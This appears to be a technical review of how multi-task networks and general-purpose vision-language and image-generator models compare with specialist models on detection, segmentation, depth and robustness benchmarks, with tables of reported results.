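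HumanSightBench uses a more lenient rule, counting a question as solved if at least one of three attempts is right. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt would pass 87.5% of the time, but would get all three attempts right only 12.5% of the time. The benchmark's scores are therefore a poor measure of reliability.

Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. Before Su and colleagues updated their results for GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed on 61.8% of the counting questions. If the models failed independently at the updated success rates, all eight would fail on only about 24% of the questions. Asking a second model to check the first may therefore help less than their separate scores suggest.

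### When tasks interfere with each other

One network for several tasks takes less storage than a separate network for each. In *Prompt Guided Transformer for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2023), five separate networks have 140.8 million weights in total, while a shared network with a small head for each task has 30.8 million. The shared network's Δm is −3.8%. Part of the loss comes from interference, where a change to the weights helps one task but harms another.

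For each task, training uses the gradient of the task's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) to find a direction in which to change the weights. The simplest method adds these directions together. Suppose a network has two shared weights, and segmentation improves fastest in the direction (3, 0) and depth estimation in the direction (−1, 1). The sum is (2, 1). Its dot product with the depth direction is 2 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −1, which is negative, so a small step along the sum makes depth estimation worse.

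PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes such conflicts. *Not All Variables Agree* (2026) describes how it compares the tasks in pairs and, where two directions conflict, removes from each the part that opposes the other:

g₁ ← g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In the example, segmentation's direction becomes (1.5, 1.5) and depth's becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (1.5, 2.5), improves both tasks, but it improves segmentation less than the plain sum would.

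Several other special optimisers followed, and their inventors usually reported better results than with the plain sum. Two papers from 2022 challenged this. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on overlapping digits, faces, street scenes and simulated robot tasks. None consistently beat the plain sum when it was used with standard protections against overfitting (learning the training images too closely). On CelebA, a collection of faces with 40 attributes to recognise, training with PCGrad took about 35 times as long as with the plain sum. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the special methods had helped mainly by limiting overfitting, which can also be done with techniques that need less computation.

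In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues gave each task's loss a fixed weight and tried many combinations of weights. Each combination produces a different compromise between the tasks, and the best compromises form a curve along which one task can improve only if another gets worse. No specialised multi-task optimiser produced results beyond this curve, and several fell clearly short of it on street scenes.

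Xin and colleagues attribute many of the earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. On CelebA, the average error was 9.35% with PCGrad, 9.23% with equal weights on the task losses and 9.07% with weights drawn at random during training. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far the network's parameters move at each step, had a much larger effect than changing the optimiser. Published CelebA errors for PCGrad alone range from 8.69% to 10.01%.

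The two papers disagree about weighting the task losses equally. Kurin and colleagues found equal weights good enough on street scenes, although the loss for segmentation was about ten times that for depth. Xin and colleagues found that balancing the losses was crucial on street scenes, and most of their best compromises gave segmentation less than a fifth of the total weight. *DenseMTL* (2022) instead gave segmentation 50 times the weight of depth. It notes that the best weights depend mainly on the loss functions, so a large weight may only make up for small loss values rather than reflect the task's importance.

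Finding good weights can take many training runs. With five tasks, trying three weights for each of four tasks relative to the fifth takes 81. A special optimiser could still be worthwhile if it found a good compromise in one run. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts fixed weights as an appealing alternative to the special methods, but identifies the search for good weights as the main open problem with this approach and proposes a way to find them within a single run. Research on resolving conflicts between gradients has also continued, including for forecasting in *Not All Variables Agree*.

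The 2022 experiments used fairly small networks, and Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings where the plain sum does worse. Xin and colleagues also tried using the extra computing time for a larger network instead of a special optimiser. In their translation experiments, a network with four times as many layers trained slightly faster than the original did with one of these optimisers, and performance improved on both tasks.

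## How good are general-purpose models across many vision tasks, and does it last when conditions change?

The best general-purpose models now match or beat some specialists at outlining objects and estimating distance, although specialists trained on data similar to the benchmark's usually do better. There is much less evidence about how generalists perform when conditions change. Researchers have tested them on corrupted photographs, paintings and comics, but no published test appears to measure a single generalist's detection, segmentation and depth estimation under controlled changes in light or weather.

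### Turning vision tasks into questions

The chains of simple questions that Ramachandran and colleagues used on GPT-4o in July 2025, a method they call prompt chaining, work for any VLM that answers in text. Their main comparison covered GPT-4o, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. The chains work as follows:

- **Detection.** The model first lists the objects in the picture. For each object, software divides the picture into a grid of nine cells and asks which cells contain part of it. The software crops away the empty cells and repeats the question until the crop fits the object closely.
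- **Segmentation.** Software divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The model names the class of each patch after seeing it alone, with its surroundings and in the whole picture.
- **Grouping.** Starting from the patch under a chosen point, the model decides which neighbouring patches belong to the same object. This continues until there are no more to add.
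- **Depth.** The model sees random pairs of patches and picks the one that is further away.
- **Surface normals.** The model compares pairs in the same way, but judges which patch faces more to the right, more upwards or more towards the camera.

For depth, the software then has to turn many comparisons into one map. Suppose the model judges a wall to be further away than a sofa, the sofa further than a table, and the wall further than the table. The software gives each patch a value x and looks for the values that minimise:

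(x_wall − x_sofa − 1)² + (x_sofa − x_table − 1)² + (x_wall − x_table − 1)²

The best solution puts the table at −0.67, the sofa at 0 and the wall at 0.67. The full formula also keeps neighbouring patches similar. The values have no units until the testers align them with the true distances.

The chains raised some models' scores and lowered others'. GPT-4o's average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 17.7 when it gave box coordinates directly and 60.6 when it used the grid. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 55.1 directly and 39.8 with the grid. Using one procedure for every model makes the comparison uniform, but it understates the ability of models that can already produce boxes.

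### What the controls show

The procedure lowers accuracy even for specialist models. Co-DETR, a specialist detector, has an average precision of 80.2 without restrictions and 51.5 when it can only choose grid cells. GPT-4o scored 31.9 under the same restrictions, so the fairer comparison is with 51.5, a gap of about 20 points rather than 48.

Two further controls, a blank image and an "oracle" that answers every question correctly, set the end points of the rescaled scores described earlier. The oracle isn't a strict upper limit, because Co-DETR's average precision in detection was slightly higher than the oracle's 50.1.

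The table compares GPT-4o with the best of the other six models and with two vision networks run through the same chains. 4M-21 is a network trained to produce many kinds of output, including boxes, segmentation maps and depth maps.

| Task | GPT-4o | Best other VLM | 4M-21 | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (AP) | 31.9 | 22.6 | 30.7 | 51.5 |
| Segmentation (mean IoU) | 44.9 | 43.0 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
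| Grouping (mean IoU) | 59.1 | 55.3 | – | 72.4 |
| Depth (AbsRel, lower is better) | 0.618 | 0.595 | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Normals, left to right (correlation) | −0.14 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Normals, up and down (correlation) | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The VLMs trailed the specialists on every task, and Ramachandran and colleagues conclude that they did notably worse on geometric tasks than on semantic ones. Rescaling GPT-4o's scores between a blind guess and the specialist leads to the same conclusion. Surface normals were the clearest weakness. A negative correlation means that a model tends to reverse a direction, for example by mistaking left-facing surfaces for right-facing ones. Llama 3.2 had the best left-to-right score but reversed up and down, and only o4-mini had a positive correlation in all three directions.

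Ramachandran and colleagues count 4M-21 among the vision specialists because it was trained for these tasks, but it performs them all with the same weights, which makes it a generalist. It nearly matches the specialists on depth and surface normals. Much of GPT-4o's deficit in geometry may therefore come from a lack of training on such tasks rather than from doing many tasks at once.

Two reasoning models, o1 and o3, did better than GPT-4o on geometry, but the comparison is biased in their favour. To save money, the researchers tested them on the ten depth images on which GPT-4o had done worst, and almost any other model would look better on images chosen this way. The full results for o4-mini are stronger evidence that reasoning helps, since it beat GPT-4o on depth and surface normals despite doing worse on segmentation.

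### Corrupted photographs

The study tested changed conditions only for classification. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNet-C, with OpenCLIP-H for comparison.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP-H | 84.4% | 67.0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 62.5% | 81% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.9% | 56.1% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 74.8% | 55.7% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 55.5% | 38.9% | 70% |
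| Llama 3.2 | 49.2% | 34.5% | 70% |
| o4-mini | 55.9% | 37.2% | 67% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.9% | 40.8% | 65% |

GPT-4o kept slightly more of its accuracy than OpenCLIP-H but still got fewer corrupted photographs right. The results were almost the same on the depth-aware corruptions of ImageNet-3DCC, where GPT-4o kept 79% of its accuracy and OpenCLIP-H kept 78%. The other VLMs lost more, so general-purpose models can be robust but aren't always.

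Some of these scores also reflect the test procedure. The models classified up to 100 pictures in one request, and o4-mini's accuracy fell sharply as the number of pictures rose. A model that mixes up the pictures gets a low score even if it recognises all of them.

Results for classification may not carry over to other tasks. In SNAP, underexposure did more harm to classifiers and overexposure to detectors, and in OOD-CV the most damaging factor depended on the task. GPT-4o's 81% is therefore a poor guide to how well it would place boxes or judge distances in the same corrupted photographs.

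### A generator that paints its answers

A model that can produce images can answer with a picture instead of through a chain of questions. Ramachandran and colleagues tried this with the image-generating version of GPT-4o, but it often added objects or shifted things out of position. Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) at Google had more success in *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*. They created Vision Banana by further training the image generator Nano Banana Pro on its original data, mixed with a small share of vision tasks whose answers were pictures.

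For segmentation, the prompt assigns a colour to each class, such as red for cats and yellow for the background. The model paints the picture in those colours, and software gives each pixel the class whose colour is nearest. In instance segmentation, nobody knows in advance how many objects there are, so the model chooses a different colour for each one.

Depth is harder to encode because distances have no upper limit. Vision Banana first squeezes each distance d, in metres, into a number between 0 and 1:

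u = 1 − (1 + d/10)^(−2)

A distance of 4 metres becomes 0.49, 10 metres becomes 0.75 and 40 metres becomes 0.96. Each number corresponds to a colour on a path from black to white along seven edges of the colour cube, whose axes are red, green and blue. With 255 steps per edge, the path has 1,785 steps. One step represents about 8 millimetres at a distance of 4 metres, 35 centimetres at 40 metres and 2 metres at 80 metres, so a small error in colour causes a much larger error in distance for faraway objects.

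The table compares the results with those of rival models, using figures reported by Gabeur and colleagues. SAM 3 is the latest model in the Segment Anything series, which specialises in outlining objects, and Depth Anything 3 specialises in estimating depth.

| Test | Vision Banana | Best zero-shot rival | Best model trained on the benchmark's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes, Cityscapes (mean IoU) | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | 84.2 (SegMan-L) |
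| Described objects, RefCOCOg (IoU) | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 83.8 (X-SAM) |
| Objects to infer, ReasonSeg (IoU) | 79.3 (with Gemini) | 77.0 (SAM 3 with Gemini) | 65.0 (LISA) |
| Separate objects, SA-Co/Gold (F1) | 47.5 (with Gemini) | 24.6 (OWLv2) | 61.2 (SAM 3 with Llama) |
| Depth in metres, four collections (delta-1) | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | – |
| Surface normals, four collections (mean error) | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) | – |

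Vision Banana also remained a good image generator. People preferred its images to Nano Banana Pro's in 53.5% of comparisons of newly generated images and 47.8% of comparisons of edited ones.

### What "beats specialists" means

Gabeur and colleagues say Vision Banana beats or rivals zero-shot specialists, but this claim doesn't cover specialists trained on a benchmark's own data. One of these, SegMan-L, trained on street scenes from Cityscapes and scored 14 points higher than Vision Banana on that benchmark. A carmaker with thousands of labelled pictures from its own cameras could train a specialist in the same way, but someone who needs to outline unusual objects without any labelled examples would need a zero-shot model such as Vision Banana.

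The same rule excludes SAM 3 from the zero-shot comparison on SA-Co/Gold, because it had trained on data from that collection. SAM 3 on its own scored 54.1 there, more than Vision Banana, and its exclusion leaves the much older OWLv2 as the official comparison. But the rule doesn't always favour Vision Banana. Lotus-2 had trained on one of the four collections in the comparison of surface normals and still had a larger average error than Vision Banana.

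The 0.4-point lead on RefCOCOg could easily be due to chance, given that the test has 4,896 descriptions. The 2.3-point lead on ReasonSeg is also uncertain because it has only 344 questions. The 4.7-point lead on Cityscapes is more convincing.

The depth result depends on which collections go into the average:

| Collection | Vision Banana | Depth Anything 3 |
|---|---|---|
| NYUv2 (rooms) | 0.948 | 0.963 |
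| ETH3D (indoors and outdoors) | 0.935 | 0.917 |
| DIODE (indoor part) | 0.917 | 0.838 |
| KITTI (roads) | 0.915 | 0.953 |
| *Average* | 0.929 | 0.918 |

Vision Banana and Depth Anything 3 each win on two collections, but Vision Banana has the higher average because of its large lead on DIODE. Without DIODE, Depth Anything 3 would lead by 0.944 to 0.933. On nuScenes, another collection of driving scenes, Vision Banana's delta-1 was only 0.643, while the specialist UniK3D reached 0.840. The coarse colour steps at long distances may partly explain the low score, but they can't fully explain it, since Vision Banana did much better on KITTI's road scenes.

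Vision Banana is at a disadvantage in this comparison because, unlike Depth Anything 3, it does not receive the camera's intrinsics, which include the focal length. The focal length helps a model estimate distance, since a distant car photographed through a zoom lens can look just like a nearby car photographed through a wide lens.

Vision Banana also relied on a second model for two of the results. For ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro first turns a question such as "what could keep me dry?" into a description of the object. For SA-Co/Gold, another Gemini model decides whether the object is in the picture. SAM 3 had similar help, so the comparison is reasonable, but these scores do not measure what Vision Banana can do alone.

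### Two open versions

Google has not released Vision Banana, so outsiders cannot repeat its tests. In November 2026, two groups published separate attempts to reproduce the method with open image generators, and both called the result Open Vision Banana.

In *Open Vision Banana*, Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the generator FLUX.2 Klein on public data. Their larger zero-shot model scored 73.9 on Cityscapes, compared with 69.9 for Vision Banana, but it did so by painting each picture 20 times with different colours for the classes and taking a vote on every pixel. With a single attempt, it averaged 65.6, about the same as SAM 3.

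Voting helps because the model often finds the right region but paints it in the wrong colour. For example, it may outline a train accurately but give it the colour that the prompt assigned to buses. When the researchers gave each region the correct label afterwards, a single attempt scored 85.9, so the outlines were much better than the ordinary score suggests. Disagreement among the votes also helps locate errors. The 6% of pixels with less than 90% agreement contained 58% of the errors.

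A zero-shot test can use images that closely resemble the model's training data. In one of their smaller experiments, Jadon and colleagues trained on two other street-scene datasets with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes. A model trained this way would still count as zero-shot on Cityscapes.

A general-purpose model can gain accuracy in one setting while losing it in another. A second version of the larger model, which also trained on some of the benchmarks' own training images, scored 99.0% on NYUv2's rooms (delta-1, after alignment with the true distances), up from the first version's 97.4%, but 83.2% on KITTI's roads, down from 95.3%. The two versions differ in other ways as well, so the extra images may not be the only cause.

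In *Open Vision Banana*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a different generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, and their model scored below Google's on every benchmark. It learned the shape of a scene but not its size. On NYUv2, the version that was best at depth had a delta-1 of 49.7%, which rose to 92.6% when software multiplied each depth map by the single factor that fitted it best. If a model places everything in a room 30% too far away, every pixel fails the delta-1 test, but dividing the whole map by 1.3 makes every pixel pass.

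The estimated size also varied between attempts, because the generator starts each picture from random noise. Combining ten attempts raised one version's delta-1 from 34.8% to 51.6%. A robot arm could not rely on a single attempt, since the same cup might appear 50 centimetres away in one and 70 in the next.

The tasks also interfered with each other. As training raised the depth score on NYUv2 from 27.8% to 49.7%, the segmentation score on Cityscapes fell from 38.6% to 29.8%. Lin and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights that all the tasks shared, so interference might be weaker in a model with more trainable weights.

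### Generators without any tuning

*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, 2026) tests how well image generators do on vision tasks without extra training. Its benchmark, ProbeGen, compares 20 models on 500 images from each of 11 existing collections. In response to a prompt, the generator draws a white shape on a black background, a grey depth map with nearer things brighter, or a red dot on each object. The same software then reads every model's pictures.

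The table gives the average IoU per image, in percent, for four of the segmentation tests. RefCOCOg and ReasonSeg contain ordinary photographs, DRAM contains paintings, and Manga109 contains Japanese comics. The last two rows show specialists combined with a VLM.

| Model | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg | Paintings | Manga |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 72.0 | 70.2 | 81.8 | 55.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 70.7 | 70.3 | 82.5 | 55.4 |
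| GPT-Image-2 | 37.9 | 41.6 | 64.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 32.0 | 25.2 | 49.4 | 13.0 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 30.9 | 21.8 | 49.9 | 9.2 |
| SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.3 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-SAMTok | 77.6 | 34.3 | 75.5 | 14.5 |

Specialists led on familiar photographs with simple descriptions, and SAMTok had trained on RefCOCOg. The two Nano Banana models led on paintings, manga and questions that require some reasoning. An average score over 500 images has a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so the 38-point lead on manga is almost certainly not due to chance.

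The results for depth estimation were different. The errors below are AbsRel in percent, measured after software aligned each depth map with the true distances, and lower is better. The speeds of the two commercial models include internet delays, so they are only a rough guide.

| Model | NYUv2 | DIODE | ScanNet | KITTI | Images per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | 4.5 | 18.6 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 828 |
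| Lotus-2 | 4.6 | 18.5 | 4.7 | 10.2 | 25 |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 5.6 | 17.1 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 1.5 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 11.2 | 29.7 | 10.6 | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 12.3 | 34.9 | 11.8 | 17.7 | 1.2 |

Nano Banana Pro's depth errors were nearly three times those of Depth Anything V2 on indoor scenes. Qwen-Edit-2511 came close to the specialist depth models and beat them on DIODE and KITTI, but its developers had included depth estimation in its training. Its result shows that a generator can be trained to estimate depth, but provides little evidence about whether generators learn to do so without that training.

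The generators are also slow. Qwen-Edit-2511 needs 40 seconds and 62 gigabytes of graphics memory to produce one depth map, while Depth Anything V2 produces more than 500 in that time with 3.5 gigabytes. A car at 50 km/h would travel over 500 metres in those 40 seconds. The difference is smaller in segmentation, where SAM 3 combined with a large vision-language model also processes only about two images per minute.

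### Counting with dots or with numbers

For counting, ProbeGen compares generators that mark each object with VLMs that give only a number. The table shows the average error and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which squares each error before averaging and then takes the square root, so large mistakes count more. If a model is wrong by 5 on each of four pictures, its average error and RMSE are both 5. If it is right on three pictures and wrong by 20 on the fourth, its average error is still 5, but its RMSE is 10.

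| Model | Type | Average error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | VLM | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | VLM | 6.7 | 19.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | Generator | 7.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | VLM | 8.6 | 44.4 |
| CountGD++ | Specialist | 16.7 | 46.7 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash had the smallest average error but sometimes made very large errors, probably in crowded scenes. Nano Banana 2 made fewer of these. The specialist model came last, which Di and colleagues attribute to unusual kinds of object that it had not trained on.

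The dot-reading software limits the generators' scores because it counts touching dots as one and can miss dots against a shelf of red packaging. But the researchers tuned the software on pictures that three of the generators had made from the same collection, which may have helped those three a little.

### Failures of format

Many of the other generators failed completely on at least one task. Di and colleagues describe two main causes. Some models redraw the scene instead of marking it, so their output no longer lines up with the original. For example, GPT-Image-1 and 1.5 produced images that looked like valid answers but had moved or replaced parts of the picture. Other models return the original picture with different colours instead of following the instruction. Several open models did this on every task.

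Neither failure proves that a model cannot recognize the object. On a subset of RefCOCOg, GPT-Image-2 scored 24.6 when the prompt specified only what to segment and 52.5 when it also specified white-on-black output. Nano Banana 2 scored about 77 with either prompt. This supports the idea that tuning such as Vision Banana's mainly trains a capable generator to give its answers in the right format.

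Format is probably only part of the explanation. None of the untuned generators, including Nano Banana Pro, could estimate surface normals reliably, while Vision Banana was on average at least as good as specialist models. The tuning may have taught Vision Banana which colours stand for which directions, some geometry, or both.

### Is there a trade-off between accuracy and robustness?

Di and colleagues conclude that specialists are more accurate on familiar data and generators more robust to change. One comparison supports this well. Nano Banana Pro scored 72.0 on RefCOCOg and 55.9 on manga, while SAM 3 with Qwen3-VL-32B scored 72.3 and 18.0. Because their RefCOCOg scores were almost the same, the gap on manga can't simply reflect one model being better overall.

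The conclusion doesn't hold for generators in general. FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Edit-2511 did worse than the SAM 3 combination on all four segmentation tests in the table, including paintings and manga. The generators that did best on photographs also did best on art, so they did not have to give up accuracy to gain robustness. The advantage seems specific to Nano Banana, and its size, data or language abilities may explain it better than the fact that it generates images.

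The evidence for robustness also comes only from segmentation. All the depth collections contain ordinary photographs or scans of real places, and ProbeGen includes no altered versions of them. The counting specialist did badly on unfamiliar objects, but the VLMs with the smallest errors on those objects were not image generators.

Nano Banana may also have seen similar pictures in training. The web is full of paintings and comics, and Google has not disclosed the model's training data. Di and colleagues argue that few of those pictures would have come with segmentation masks, so a generator is unlikely to have learned to segment manga from examples. That is plausible, but training on the pictures without masks may still have helped. The experiments described earlier found that much of CLIP's success on drawings came from training on images in the same style. If Nano Banana was trained on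 millions of comic pages and SAM 3 mostly on photographs, manga would be a new style only for SAM 3.

Someone who wants to segment comics can ignore this distinction and choose Nano Banana. The distinction matters for predicting how a model will perform on images that are rare on the web, such as dark, grainy pictures from security cameras. A model that handles many styles of art well may have no advantage on those images.

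### The newest models

Newer models had replaced most of those in the prompt-chaining study by the time Ramachandran and colleagues presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. The broadest recent comparison is Roboflow's *Vision Evals* (2026), which a company that sells computer vision tools updated on 10 November. It gives 68 models the same pictures and covers five tasks. These are the results in percent for three leading commercial models and the best open one:

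| Model | Detection | Counting | Identification | Reading text | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 84.5 | 90.1 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 91.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.6 | 86.5 | 96.9 | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 84.7 | 80.2 | 96.9 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 65.7 | 64.9 | 85.4 | – | 62.0 |

The detection scores are average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5. GPT-4o reached 60.6 on this metric in the prompt-chaining study. The images and procedures differ between studies, so the gap in scores measures progress only roughly, but current models clearly no longer need a chain of grid questions to find objects.

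GPT-6 Astra's low score for grounding and counting in HumanSightBench shows that high scores on these pictures do not mean the tasks are solved. Roboflow also uses another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to grade answers on counting, identification and reasoning, so any mistakes it makes affect the scores.

The comparison leaves out segmentation, depth and surface normals, the tasks on which earlier VLMs were furthest behind or hardest to test. It also doesn't separate results by lighting, weather or camera. A buyer can use it to choose a model for ordinary pictures, but not to tell which model will perform best at night.

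### The missing test of light and weather

Researchers routinely test specialist models this way. *LiDSeg* (2026), a method for segmenting street scenes in bad weather, reports separate results for night and for weather such as fog, rain and snow. At night, three of the networks in its comparison had a mean IoU of about 55 to 56%. They scored about 94% on the road surface but only 39 to 41% on people. This gap matters a great deal for driving, and an average over all conditions would hide it.

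RoboStressBench comes closest to testing whether general-purpose models still perform well when conditions change, but its before-and-after comparison doesn't separate lighting from the other changes, and it has no depth maps or full segmentation. In one experiment, Jadon and colleagues used ACDC's photographs of bad weather and night for training, but tested on Cityscapes, which has no such conditions.

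Vision Banana's depth accuracy (delta-1) ranged across datasets from 0.643 on nuScenes to 0.948 on NYUv2, which gives a hint of how much conditions might matter. But the datasets differ in cameras, distances and types of scene all at once, so the range cannot be attributed to light or weather.

ACDC and MUSES already provide the materials for a better test, and the extra sensors in MUSES could supply true distances. Testers could run one generalist and a set of specialists on both datasets, score segmentation and depth for the same scenes, and see whether the generalist fails at both tasks together or at one at a time.
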